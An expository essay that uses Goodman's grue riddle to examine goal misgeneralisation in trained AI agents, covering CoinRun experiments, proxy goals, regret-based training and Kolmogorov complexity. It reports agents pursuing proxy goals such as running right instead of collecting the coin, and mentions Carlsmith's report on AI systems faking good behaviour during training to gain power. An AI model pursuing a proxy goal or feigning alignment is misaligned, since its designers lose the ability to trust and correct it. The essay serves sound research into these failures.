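# Goodman's grue problem and the simplicity of learned goals

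## The grue riddle and the problem of choosing between learned goals

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman set out the new riddle of induction in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Goodman used an invented colour word, "grue", to argue that the same observations can support two generalisations equally well even if they contradict each other about unobserved cases.

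The riddle has since become relevant to artificial intelligence. Engineers train an AI system on a limited set of situations, and several goals could account for good performance in all of them. A common argument is that training will tend to produce the simplest of these goals, which may not be the one the engineers had in mind. This assumes that one goal really is simpler than another. Grue is the standard illustration of how such a comparison can depend on the vocabulary of the person making it.

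### Hume's problem and Goodman's

Goodman's riddle follows an older problem, which David Hume raised in 1748 when he asked why the bread that has nourished him so far gives him any reason to expect nourishment from the next loaf. Hume argues in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* that pure logic cannot supply the reason, because there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature changes. One can conceive of something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. Experience cannot supply the reason either, because every argument from experience assumes that the future will be like the past, and using such an argument to defend that assumption is circular. Henderson calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle in *The Problem of Induction*. Hume attributed people's reliance on it to custom, a habit of mind rather than a piece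 of reasoning, and did not tell them to stop relying on it.

Goodman thought that this problem had no solution and needed none. Speaks (2006) explains Goodman's reasoning in the lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction*. We justify a particular deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic, and we justify the rules by showing that they fit the deductions we accept. Goodman called this circle "a virtuous one" and held that induction can be justified in the same way. The remaining task is to state the rules of induction, and Goodman ran into trouble at the first step.

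The natural first rule is that a generalisation gains support from its instances. Goodman's examples show that this works for only some generalisations. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son gives no reason to think that the other men there are third sons. Goodman called a predicate projectible when observed cases license us to extend it to unobserved ones, and the task became to say which predicates are projectible. Excluding obvious accidents, such as the room of third sons, is not enough, because the bad generalisation in the grue case has exactly the same evidence behind it as the good one.

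### Grue and bleen

Choose some moment in the future and call it *t*. Goodman's two words then have these meanings:

- A thing is **grue** if it is green and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is blue and no one examines it before *t*.
- A thing is **bleen** if it is blue and someone examines it before *t*, or if it is green and no one examines it before *t*.

An object doesn't have to change colour to stay grue. A green stone that a jeweller examines today is grue now and will still be grue after *t*, because someone examined it before *t*. A blue stone that stays underground until after *t* is also grue, and has been all along.

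Suppose people have examined a thousand emeralds, all before *t*, and found every one green. Each is therefore also grue. If instances support a generalisation, these emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" to the same degree. But the first generalisation implies that an emerald no one will dig up until after *t* is green, while the second implies that it is blue. The same evidence therefore supports two incompatible predictions. If the definition of grue used red or white instead of blue, the same emeralds would support a prediction of red or white.

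Collecting more emeralds does not help, so long as the collecting takes place before *t*, because every new green stone is one more grue stone. Probability theory makes this exact. Each hypothesis, given that the stones come to light before *t*, assigns probability 1 to their being green. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence, then gives

P(all green | data) / P(all grue | data) = P(all green) / P(all grue).

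Observing a thousand green emeralds does not change the odds between the green and grue hypotheses, so whatever makes the green hypothesis more credible was there before the first observation.

Hume wanted a reason to expect the future to resemble the past. Goodman's problem is that this expectation has no definite content until we say which resemblances count. Even if we grant Hume's Uniformity Principle, so that unobserved emeralds will resemble observed ones, we still don't know whether they will resemble them in being green or in being grue, and they cannot do both. The American logician Quine (1963) generalized the problem by observing that any two things belong together to as many classes as any other two things do, so how similar they are depends on which classes one treats as basic.

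### The symmetry between the two vocabularies

Most people's first response is that grue is a cheat, because its definition contains a time and the definition of green does not. On this view, a sensible rule of induction would leave out predicates with a time built into them. Norton (2004) remarks in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New* that grue would have been a short-lived gimmick if there had been no reply to this objection. Goodman's reply rests on a small piece of logic, which the following table gives in full.

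| | Examined before *t* | Not examined before *t* |
|---|---|---|
| **Green** | grue | bleen |
| **Blue** | bleen | grue |

The table defines grue and bleen in terms of green, blue and *t*, but we can also use it to define green and blue in terms of grue, bleen and *t*. A thing is green if and only if it is grue and examined before *t*, or bleen and not examined before *t*. This follows from the original definitions, since a thing examined before *t* is grue exactly when it is green, and a thing not examined before *t* is bleen exactly when it is green. By the same reasoning, a thing is blue if and only if it is bleen and examined before *t*, or grue and not examined before *t*.

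People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their ordinary colour words would need no clock to explain them. If a visitor tried to teach them "green", they would have to define it as "grue if examined before *t*, and otherwise bleen", and they would complain that the visitor's word has a time built into it. Their complaint is as good as ours, because whether a definition contains a time depends on which words one starts from, not on green and grue themselves. Norton calls this a perfect symmetry, since swapping green with grue and blue with bleen throughout turns each pair of definitions into the other. Such a swap is a relabelling, a one-to-one redescription of the same facts in other basic terms. Any purely formal merit that someone claims for green has a counterpart, under the relabelling, that belongs to grue.

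Rudolf Carnap proposed a better version of the objection, which Richard Swinburne defended in 1968. On Swinburne's account, a predicate is qualitative if one can tell whether it applies to a thing without knowing the thing's relation in space or time to some particular object, event, time or place. Looking is enough to tell whether a thing is green, but to tell whether it is grue one must also know the date, so only green is qualitative. The symmetry of the definitions does not affect this result, because Swinburne's test concerns how people find out whether a word applies, not how they define it.

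Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, find the test both too strict and too lax. It is too strict because some good inductions, such as estimating from a random sample what share of a group was born in France, use predicates tied to a place. It is too lax because one can build a bad predicate from wholly qualitative parts, by joining complete descriptions of each member of the sample with "or" and adding "or is purple" at the end. Every member of the sample satisfies this predicate, but hardly anything else fits one of the descriptions, so projecting it amounts to predicting that everything else is purple.

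Thorn and Schurz invent a character, Tamara, for a different purpose, but she also bears on Swinburne's test. Tamara has a sensor that lights up for grue things, and she does not know the date. She can tell that an emerald is grue by checking the sensor, but to learn that it is green she has to find out the date. A defender of Swinburne can answer that the sensor must contain a clock, which seems right. But this answer moves the difference between green and grue from the words to the physical makeup of whatever does the observing, which is a different sort of fact from the one the objection began with.

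Norton accepts the symmetry but disputes how far it reaches. He argues that in ordinary circumstances, facts distinguish the green description of emeralds from the grue one, and an account of induction can use them. The symmetry becomes perfect only in contrived settings, for instance if someone relabels the whole of science along with the emeralds. In that case we may have two notations for the same facts, much as a physicist can add a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere without changing the path of any planet. If Norton is right, either some fact outside the two definitions breaks the tie between green and grue, or the two may not be different claims at all. Goodman's own tie-breaker was that "green" is better entrenched, meaning that speakers have a longer record of successfully projecting it.

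### Why choosing the simpler hypothesis does not decide

When two hypotheses fit the data equally well, scientists usually choose the simpler one, and "all emeralds are green" looks simpler than its rival. *What is the Problem of Simplicity?* (Sober, 2002) examines an attempt to say why. Sober's version of grue depends on the date, not on when someone examines an object. Before 2050 an object is grue if it is green, and after 2050 it is grue if it is blue. The hypothesis that emeralds are always green involves no change, while the hypothesis that they are green until 2050 and blue afterwards involves one. If simplicity means postulating fewer changes, the first hypothesis is simpler.

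The same two hypotheses can be restated using "grue" and "bleen". The first becomes "emeralds are grue until 2050 and bleen afterwards", and the second becomes "emeralds are always grue". Their content is the same, but now only the first involves a change, in what Sober calls the emeralds' "gruler". Counting changes gives an answer only after someone has decided whether to count changes of colour or changes of gruler.

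Counting symbols does not settle the choice either. One could measure a hypothesis by its description length, the length of the shortest string that names it in some fixed language. But Sober points out that the green hypothesis has the shorter expression in a language with words for colours but none for grulers, and the grue hypothesis has the shorter one in a language with words for grulers but none for colours. In a language with both sets of words, the two expressions are equally long. One can stipulate a language, but then one needs a reason for choosing it.

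Quine had already reached the same conclusion without using the emerald example. If the basic concepts of each of two conceptual schemes are derivative in the other, then one hypothesis may be simpler in the first scheme and its rival simpler in the second. He asked how, in that case, simplicity could carry "any peculiar presumption of objective truth". His partial answer was that human perception and standards of testing are biased toward what we find simple, so simple hypotheses get confirmed more often. He suspected that this bias is deep-seated, but left open whether it accounts for the whole role of simplicity in science.

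Neth's *Goodman's New Riddle of Induction Explained in Words of One Syllable* gives a useful check on any proposed tie-breaker. We should make sure that people who are used to grue could not use our grounds for preferring green, word for word, to support grue. Saying only that our term is simpler fails this check, because they could say the same of theirs.

### Goals that fit the same training

A neural network is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Its architecture, which is fixed, determines how the parameters combine with an input, such as a camera image, to produce an output, such as a movement of a robot's wheels. Training starts with roughly random parameters. A program runs the network on an example, scores the output, and estimates for each parameter whether a slight increase would make the score better or worse. It then adjusts every parameter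 slightly in the better direction and repeats the process with the next example, often millions of times. In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward that depends on the results of the network's actions. Engineers choose what to reward, but no one writes a goal into the network, and the repeated adjustments determine the final parameters.

Suppose engineers use rewards to train a robot to carry parcels to a loading bay. In every training warehouse, the loading bay happens to have a yellow floor, and no other room does. Getting parcels to the loading bay is the intended goal, the one the designers want the system to pursue. Getting parcels onto yellow floor is a proxy goal, which earns the same reward in training but can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. A robot with either goal would make the same deliveries in every training warehouse. In a building with a grey-floored loading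 bay and a yellow-floored canteen, a robot with the intended goal would take parcels to the loading bay, while one with the proxy goal would take them to the canteen.

The reward depends only on what happens in training, so it is the same for two goals that lead to the same behaviour in every training situation. Adding more warehouses with yellow bays would not separate the goals, just as observing more emeralds before *t* does not separate green from grue. A warehouse with a grey bay would separate these two goals, but other goals would still lead to the same behaviour in all the training warehouses, such as carrying parcels to the loading bay unless the building is bigger than any in training.

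If a trained robot nonetheless ends up with one goal and not the other, something besides the rewards made the difference. Researchers call it inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites the No Free Lunch theorems for the claim that learning is impossible without such a bias. In neural networks the bias is largely unintended. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), a philosophical paper on why networks can fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, stresses that no one designed their learning algorithms to have it. The usual explanation for their good predictions is a bias toward simple models, but the paper objects that this doesn't explain why such a bias should be a good one.

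Calling the bias a preference for simplicity may also explain less than it seems to. According to *Solomonoff induction* (2026), which examines a mathematical theory of ideal prediction, any predictor corresponds to some way of measuring description length, and so has some kind of simplicity bias. A learner that settled on grue would be favouring the simpler hypothesis by its own measure. The claim that training favours the simpler goal is therefore safe to make about any training procedure, but it predicts nothing until someone specifies the measure and gives evidence that this measure describes how networks learn.

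The emerald riddle is about what a person ought to believe, while the robot case is about what a physical process will produce. This difference may matter a great deal. The process has a particular architecture and starting point, which don't change when someone redescribes the goals. So there may be a fact about which goal training yields even if no goal is simpler than another in every vocabulary. It is harder to say whether there is also a fact about which goal is simpler. Perhaps something about the goals themselves makes one simpler however they are described. Or perhaps every such ranking holds only relative to a descriptive language, an architecture or a set of features, and then anyone who argues that training will produce the simpler goal first has to specify what the ranking is relative to.

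## Intended goal and proxy goal as rival generalisations

A parcel robot that has worked only in warehouses with yellow-floored loading bays is in much the same position as a person who has examined emeralds only before *t*. The parallel holds point by point:

| The emerald riddle | Training an AI system |
|---|---|
| Emeralds examined before *t* | Situations that occur in training |
| The colour of each examined emerald | The reward for behaviour in each training situation |
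| "All emeralds are green" | The intended goal |
| "All emeralds are grue" | The proxy goal |
| Emeralds not examined before *t* | Situations that arise only after training |

In both columns, the two candidates fit everything observed and differ only in the cases in the last row. So the rewards cannot favour either goal.

Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases in which a trained system keeps its skills in new situations but behaves as if it were pursuing a proxy goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state exactly when a training situation fails to separate two goals. They treat a goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each step a system takes. A policy, written π, is a rule that maps what the system observes to what it does. V(π; θ) is the total reward that policy π can expect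 in situation θ, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Situation θ does not distinguish the goals if

argmax V_proxy(π; θ) ⊆ argmax V_intended(π; θ).

In words, every policy that does best by the proxy goal also does best by the intended goal.

This condition holds in only one direction, so it is weaker than the relation between green and grue. An emerald examined before *t* is green if and only if it is grue. But suppose the left half of a loading bay is yellow, the right half is grey, and both are equally far from the entrance. A robot with the intended goal can use either half, while a robot with the yellow-floor goal must use the left. The yellow-floor robot still earns the full reward, so training does not correct its goal. A proxy goal can therefore survive training without matching the intended goal as closely as grue matches green.

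### CoinRun

The best-known experiment on goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a video game that Cobbe and colleagues introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past lava, monsters and other obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The player is rewarded only for collecting the coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can train an agent (a system that chooses actions) on one large set and test it on new ones.

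In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to choose the player's moves in a video game from the screen image. Training ran for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels. In every level the coin was next to the wall at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward. To separate the two goals, they then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

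The agents still avoided the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues report in the 2022 conference version of the paper that this behaviour was consistent across ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds.

An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would miss the coin if it were invisible. Their agents missed it slightly less often than that. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with a different baseline, a script that chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down and to the right. The trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels and the script in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference of 3.63 percentage points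 to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one of their examples, the agent jumps repeatedly against the right-hand wall while the coin is in view behind the agent.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2% of the training levels. These agents went for the coin far more reliably in the test levels, and larger percentages improved this further. In the levels with a randomly placed coin, the two goals lead to different actions, as they would for the parcel robot at a grey loading bay.

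"Go to the right-hand end" is ambiguous, because it could mean moving right or moving to the end wall. Langosco and colleagues separated these goals by building levels with an end wall that the player could pass through. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it kept going, so they concluded that the agent's goal was to move right.

The critic, a second part of the same network, behaved differently. The actor chooses the moves, while the critic estimates how much reward is still to come, and these estimates help to determine how training adjusts the actor. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different parts of the levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. They were highest when the player was touching the wall but had not yet passed through it. The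 designers had rewarded collecting the coin, the critic gave its highest estimates at the wall, and the actor moved right, but in every training level these three goals led to the same behaviour.

An agent can also fail in a new environment because it has lost its skills, so Langosco and colleagues needed a way to tell a wrong goal from incompetence. They compare two explanations of an agent's path. One treats the agent as pursuing some goal from a list, and the other as a device that follows a fixed rule from inputs to actions. An agent misgeneralises its goal if it earns low reward and the goal-based explanation makes its path more probable than the device explanation does.

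They tried the definition on scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. One script walked reliably to the square where the goal had been in training, although the goal had moved. The method gave this path a 0.9999 probability of coming from a goal-directed agent. Another script moved randomly when it started from an unfamiliar square, and its path received a probability of 0.0674.

The definition does not specify how low a reward has to be to count as low, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out. The definition also needs a list of possible goals and a weight for each. In the grid, Langosco and colleagues treated every square as a possible goal and weighted them equally, but CoinRun has no such obvious list. An observer who infers goals from behaviour has to decide in advance which goals are likely, so a version of Goodman's problem arises for the observer as well as for the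 learner.

### Other cases and later findings

Shah and colleagues collected further cases in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), stressing that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers have specified the reward correctly. In one case, an agent in a simulated 3D world had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which changed from one episode to the next. During training, an expert player visited the spheres in the right order, so following the expert earned as much reward as working out the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a player that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed this player and accumulated negative reward.

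Another case is close to Goodman's own example because time separates the two goals. An agent moved around a grid where apples earned reward, monsters attacked, and picking up a shield let it destroy a monster. The researchers trained the agent on episodes of 25 steps, which were usually too short for it to destroy all the monsters, so collecting shields was nearly always worthwhile. When they then ran episodes of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, even though only the apples still had any value. The goals "collect shields as protection" and "collect shields" had led to much the same behaviour up to step 25, but led to different behaviour afterwards.

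These experiments, from 2021 and 2022, used small networks in simple worlds. Later researchers have asked how much evidence against a proxy goal is enough to displace it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a proxy goal does not have to fit the training perfectly. Suppose a share α of the training situations distinguish the two goals, and the total reward in each situation lies between 0 and 1. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal loses at most 1 in each distinguishing situation and nothing in the others, so on average it falls short of the best policy by at most α.

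Real training doesn't find the best policy exactly. If it can stop at any policy within a margin ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may end up with the proxy policy. For example, if the margin is 0.05 and 2% of situations distinguish the goals, a policy that gets all of them wrong is still within the margin. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not try to model inductive bias, which would determine whether it happens.

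A single green emerald that no one examined before *t* would refute "all emeralds are grue", but a CoinRun level with a displaced coin only lowers the average reward of an agent that runs to the right. If such levels are rare enough, the loss may be too small for training to remove the habit.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games in which they could set the share of levels that distinguished the intended goal from the proxy goal. In one, a mouse earned reward for reaching a piece of cheese that was usually in the top left corner. In another, the cheese usually lay on a dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. With standard training, the mouse in the corner and chest games kept pursuing the proxy goal until about 10% of levels distinguished the two goals. In the dish game, 1% was enough.

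Langosco and colleagues had seen something similar when they placed the cheese at random within a region in one corner of a maze. As they enlarged the region, heading for the corner became a less reliable way to find the cheese, but the agent kept doing it until the region was quite large.

These percentages allow a rough comparison of goals without choosing a vocabulary. If 10% of the levels must count against a proxy goal before the network stops learning it, the set-up favours that goal more strongly than if 1% is enough. But each percentage depends on the particular pair of goals, game, network and training method, and on how much reward the proxy policy loses in a distinguishing level, so it isn't a pure measure of simplicity.

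Selecting training levels differently can lower the share that must distinguish the goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested selecting levels by regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns and the most that any policy could earn in the same level. A second program searches for levels with high regret and trains the agent on those. If the mouse ignores the cheese, these tend to be levels where the cheese is not in the corner. When 1% of the levels in the corner game distinguished the goals, all the regret-based methods produced agents that went for the cheese, while standard training failed.

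The results were worse in the chest game, where one regret-based method underperformed standard training because its estimates of the highest possible reward were unreliable. When the original supply contained no distinguishing levels, a regret-based method succeeded only if it could create some by editing existing ones. All of this assumes that the designers can supply the correct reward in distinguishing levels.

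Armstrong and colleagues tried to find the intended goal using a proprietary algorithm called ACE. After ordinary CoinRun training, their agent explored 50 levels with displaced coins, without reward, and recorded what it encountered. ACE compared these records with the training data and proposed two reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could then choose between them by looking at an image of success under each. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two functions, with no human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

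The human choice supplied one bit of information, enough to choose between two goals. ACE had already narrowed a very large set of goals that fit the training data to those two, one of which happened to be the intended goal. That narrowing was most of the solution to the riddle, and it depended on which features the algorithm used to describe the game. The test covers a single game, so it is hard to know how often such a short list would include the intended goal elsewhere.

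### Coins, walls and croins

The two competing goals in CoinRun are both familiar, whereas Goodman's riddle compares a familiar word with a contrived one. This difference matters for claims about simplicity, as a small example shows.

Suppose that a language, A, has the words "coin", "end wall", "if" and "training-type". Each costs one token, the unit in which the example measures description length. A level is training-type if it has one of the backgrounds that appeared in training. Now define two new words:

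- The **croin** is the coin in training-type levels and the end wall in all other levels.
- The **crall** is the end wall in training-type levels and the coin in all other levels.

In language A, it takes one token to describe reaching the coin and one to describe reaching the end wall. Reaching the croin takes four, "if training-type coin end wall", which means the coin if the level is training-type and the end wall otherwise.

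All four goals earn the same reward in training, where the coin is always beside the end wall. In a level with a new background and a displaced coin, an agent that pursues the croin goes to the wall, and one that pursues the crall goes to the coin. In a level with a familiar background and a displaced coin, they do the opposite. (The background matters to the example. If "training-type" meant "with the coin beside the wall", the croin and the end wall would be in the same place in every level.)

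Language B also has "if" and "training-type", but its other two words are "croin" and "crall". Reaching the croin now takes one token to describe and reaching the coin takes four, because the coin has to be written as "if training-type croin crall". This description is correct because the coin is the croin in training-type levels and the crall in all others.

| Goal | Tokens in language A | Tokens in language B |
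|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 1 | 4 |
| Reach the end wall | 1 | 4 |
| Reach the croin | 4 | 1 |
| Reach the crall | 4 | 1 |

Choosing between "coin" and "croin" is an instance of Goodman's riddle, which his criterion of entrenchment would settle. It excludes "croin" and "crall" as contrived because, unlike "coin", they are not entrenched.

Entrenchment does not help choose between the coin and the end wall. Each takes one token in A and four in B, so they tie in both languages, and excluding contrived predicates does not break the tie. CoinRun involves this kind of contest. "Coin", "end wall" and "right" are all well entrenched, and they pass Swinburne's test equally well, since looking at the screen is enough to identify each.

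Ordinary vocabularies can break the tie, but different vocabularies favour different goals. A language for describing game controls might have "right" as a basic word and no word for coins, so that a coin would have to be described as a "small round yellow thing". Moving right would then be simpler to state than getting the coin. A language for listing objects might have "coin" as a basic word and no words for directions, so that moving right would become moving "away from the starting wall". Getting the coin would then be simpler to state. Neither language contains anything like grue, and both could be useful.

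So excluding gruesome goals is not enough, because the choice among several reasonable vocabularies may still decide whether the intended goal or the proxy goal is simpler. One could reply that counting words is too crude, and that a serious measure would count everything needed to pick out a coin from the pixels on a screen. Such a measure would probably assign different complexities to the coin and the wall, but it would also need its own language for describing pixels and the operations on them.

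### Where the parallel breaks down

An emerald that no one examines before *t* already has a colour, and when someone digs it up, people who expected blue may find out that they were wrong. An agent in a CoinRun test level gets no such correction. If its goal is to move right, it reaches the right-hand end and succeeds by that standard. The agent that followed the wrong player around the coloured spheres did accumulate negative reward, but training had ended, so the reward no longer changed the agent's parameters.

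The philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a consequence from this difference in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power. One explanation for the success of neural networks is that real-world patterns tend to be simple, so a learner that prefers simple patterns tends to find the true ones. Carlsmith notes that this explanation applies less readily to goals because, setting aside some forms of moral realism (the view that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks), there are no "true goals" for such a learner to find.

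Carlsmith allows that training might favour simple goals anyway. He compares this to a person who does not believe in moral facts but still prefers a simpler morality, because simpler theories tend to be more likely to be true in subjects where there are facts to find. Neural networks might carry a preference for simplicity from one domain to another in the same way, but the success of simple theories in science is not direct evidence that they do.

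CoinRun does have a true goal in one sense. The game's code gives the reward for the coin wherever the coin is, so there is a correct answer for every level, including those that the agent did not encounter in training. But the code records what the designers want, and an agent that runs to the right has made no mistake about the world. It may even represent the coin's position accurately.

In another maze test, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent usually chose the gem. They call this misgeneralisation only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. The training reward fits either intended goal, collecting lines or collecting yellow objects, and no later discovery about lines or gems would show which one was right.

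An accurate picture of the world is useful for almost any goal, so training tends to favour better predictions whatever the agent pursues. It does not similarly favour the intended goal over a proxy that earns the same reward. This weakens one familiar argument for expecting simple goals, which is that simple hypotheses are often true. The training process itself might still favour simple goals, but that claim needs separate evidence.

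Such evidence can exist, because the learner is a physical device, and its behaviour does not depend on anyone's choice between languages A and B. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable, the agents could have stopped at it or gone through it, and they went through. This settled a question about two goals that fit the training equally well, and it did so without any ranking of the goals by simplicity. (Whether a system has one definite goal is a further question, and the disagreement between the actor and the critic is a reason to ask it.)

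Researchers can sometimes see what a system has learned before they test it. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no tests that a person can read. The agent learned to cross a small grid where the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava was always in the same place. The tree showed that the agent had learned only to keep an empty square on its left, which meant following the wall, and to avoid stepping into lava. It had not learned to reach the goal or find a way around the lava. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as the tree had suggested.

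Physical facts can therefore settle which rule a system has learned, within the limits of what anyone has tested, but they do not yet show that the system learned it because it was simpler. Armstrong and colleagues write that when the training data leave the intended goal open, an AI system selects the simplest goal that fits. Langosco and colleagues, more cautiously, expect proxy goals to be easier to learn, either because a proxy uses features that are "simpler or more favored by the inductive biases of the model", or because it supplies reward more often.

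The claim that an agent learns whatever its inductive biases favour fits every possible result. Testing a claim about simplicity would require ranking the coin, the wall and the right-hand direction by simplicity before training, using a measure whose predictions could turn out to be wrong. None of the CoinRun experiments did this. If the agents had run for the coin, someone could have explained that a coin is a single distinctive object and therefore a simpler target than the end of a level.

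## Description length and the choice of programming language

The two small languages that gave opposite rankings of the coin and the croin had four words each and no way to define new ones. In a programming language, a programmer can write any procedure that a computer can carry out, including one that finds a coin in an image, and can define any words the language lacks. So programming languages might give the same rankings of goals by simplicity even where small vocabularies give different ones.

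A theorem from the 1960s seems to support this hope. It limits how much the length of a thing's shortest description can differ between any two programming languages. Carlsmith notes that people who discuss complexity often ignore the choice of language for this reason. But the limit may be too loose to determine which of two particular goals has the shorter description.

### Kolmogorov complexity

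A computer can be treated as a device that reads a program, which is a string of 0s and 1s, and either prints another string or runs forever. A computer is universal if it can imitate every other computer. This means that for each other computer, some string of bits, called a prefix, makes the universal computer treat everything after the prefix exactly as that other computer would. Ordinary programming languages are universal in this sense if we ignore limits on memory. A universal computer and the language of its programs are interchangeable here.

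The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *s* on a universal computer U is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U print *s*:

K_U(s) = min { |p| : U(p) = s }

Here |p| is the number of bits in program *p*. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a million times. The first million binary digits of π look patternless but also have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself.

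Applying the measure to a goal requires writing the goal as a string in an agreed notation, such as a formula that assigns a reward to every possible screen of a game. The complexity of "get the coin" is then the length of the shortest program that prints the formula. The formula has to specify which patterns of pixels count as a coin, so the measure includes information that the word "coin" leaves out.

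No general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Showing that a string has a complexity of 60 bits requires showing that no shorter program prints it, but some shorter programs may run for a very long time, and no general method can tell whether they will eventually stop. Writing a program for a goal therefore gives only an upper limit on the goal's complexity. Even if the shortest known program for the proxy goal is shorter than the shortest known program for the intended goal, an undiscovered program could reverse the order.

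Suppose, though, that we could calculate the exact complexity of every goal. The numbers would still depend on U.

### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be universal computers. Because U is universal, it has a prefix *x* that makes it imitate V, so that U(xp) = V(p) for every program *p*. Programmers call *x* an interpreter, meaning a program for U that runs programs written for V.

Now let *p* be the shortest program that makes V print some string *s*. Then *xp*, the interpreter followed by that program, makes U print *s*. It may not be U's shortest program for *s*, but the shortest cannot be longer than this, so

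K_U(s) ≤ K_V(s) + |x|.

The same reasoning with an interpreter *y*, which makes V imitate U, gives

K_V(s) ≤ K_U(s) + |y|.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, proves the theorem in this form, with a separate constant for each direction. If *c* is the length of the longer interpreter, the two results combine into the usual statement:

|K_U(s) − K_V(s)| ≤ c for every string s.

The number *c*, called the translation constant, depends on the two languages but not on *s*, because the same interpreter works for every program. If *c* is a thousand bits, the two languages may give very different description lengths for a string that one of them can describe in fifty bits, but they must give nearly the same length for a string that needs ten million.

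This leads to a condition for comparing goals. Suppose that on U the proxy goal is more complex than the intended goal by a gap of *g* bits. Switching to V can shorten the proxy goal by at most *c* bits and lengthen the intended goal by at most *c* bits, so

K_V(proxy) − K_V(intended) ≥ g − 2c.

The intended goal is certain to remain the simpler one only if *g* is greater than 2*c*. With a translation constant of a thousand bits, a gap of five thousand bits is safe and a gap of five hundred is not. (Keeping the two interpreters separate gives a slightly better condition, that *g* must exceed |x| + |y|.)

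### A machine that reverses the ranking

Suppose the intended goal takes 40 bits to describe in U and the proxy goal takes 60. Real goals would probably need many more. Define V as follows. If the first bit of its program is 0, V prints the proxy goal and stops. If the first bit is 1, V runs U on the remaining bits.

V is universal, since after reading a 1 it can do whatever U can do. It gives these complexities:

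| Goal | Bits on U | Bits on V |
|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 40 | 41 |
| Proxy goal | 60 | 1 |
| Any other goal | k | k + 1 |

The invariance theorem holds for this pair of machines. V needs only one bit to simulate U, but simulating V on U takes an interpreter that contains the proxy goal. Since K_U(proxy) is 60 and K_V(proxy) is 1, the interpreter takes at least 59 bits. A gap of more than 2*c* would have guaranteed the same ranking on both machines, but 2*c* is at least 118 bits and the gap is only 20.

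If a language V describes some goal in far fewer bits than U does, V must already contain information about that goal, and an interpreter has to supply this information to U. The translation constant is therefore at least as large as the difference between the two description lengths. If V describes the goal in almost no bits, the constant is at least about as large as the goal's complexity on U, and the theorem places no useful limit on how much the two languages can differ on that goal.

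A difference in program length can mean a very large difference in probability. Suppose a machine reads its program one bit at a time from fair coin tosses and can tell where the program ends. The chance of producing a particular program of L bits is 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves it. The probability that the machine prints a given string is called the string's algorithmic probability. If we count only the shortest program for each goal, the intended goal is about a million times as probable as the proxy under U, and the proxy is about a trillion times as probable as the intended goal under V.

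Müller uses a similar machine to show how much can depend on this choice. He takes a string of a million random bits and builds it into an otherwise ordinary universal computer, so that the computer prints the string when it reads 0. The probability of the string is about 2^(−1,000,000) on the ordinary computer and more than one half on the altered one. The first value seems clearly better, but, as Müller points out, the theory treats all universal computers as equal.

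The construction also works for longer lists. Five possible goals from CoinRun are moving right, reaching the end wall, getting the coin, reaching the croin and reaching the crall. For any ordering of these goals, we can build a machine that prints the first on reading 0, the second on 10, the third on 110, the fourth on 1110 and the fifth on 11110. After 11111 it runs U. This machine is universal and gives the goals complexities of one to five bits in the chosen order. So for every ranking of a finite list of goals, some universal language produces that ranking.

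The theorem's guarantee depends on whether we choose the languages or the goals first. If we choose two languages first, there is a fixed constant such that they agree on which of two goals is simpler whenever the goals' description lengths differ by more than twice that constant. If we choose two goals first, there is always a universal language that reverses their order. When we compare a particular intended goal with a particular proxy, we have chosen the goals first, so the second case applies.

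In any language, at most 1,023 goals can have descriptions shorter than ten bits, because there are only 1,023 strings that short. Most goals are therefore complex in every language. This limits how many goals can be simple, but it doesn't determine which ones are.

### Vocabulary and expressive power

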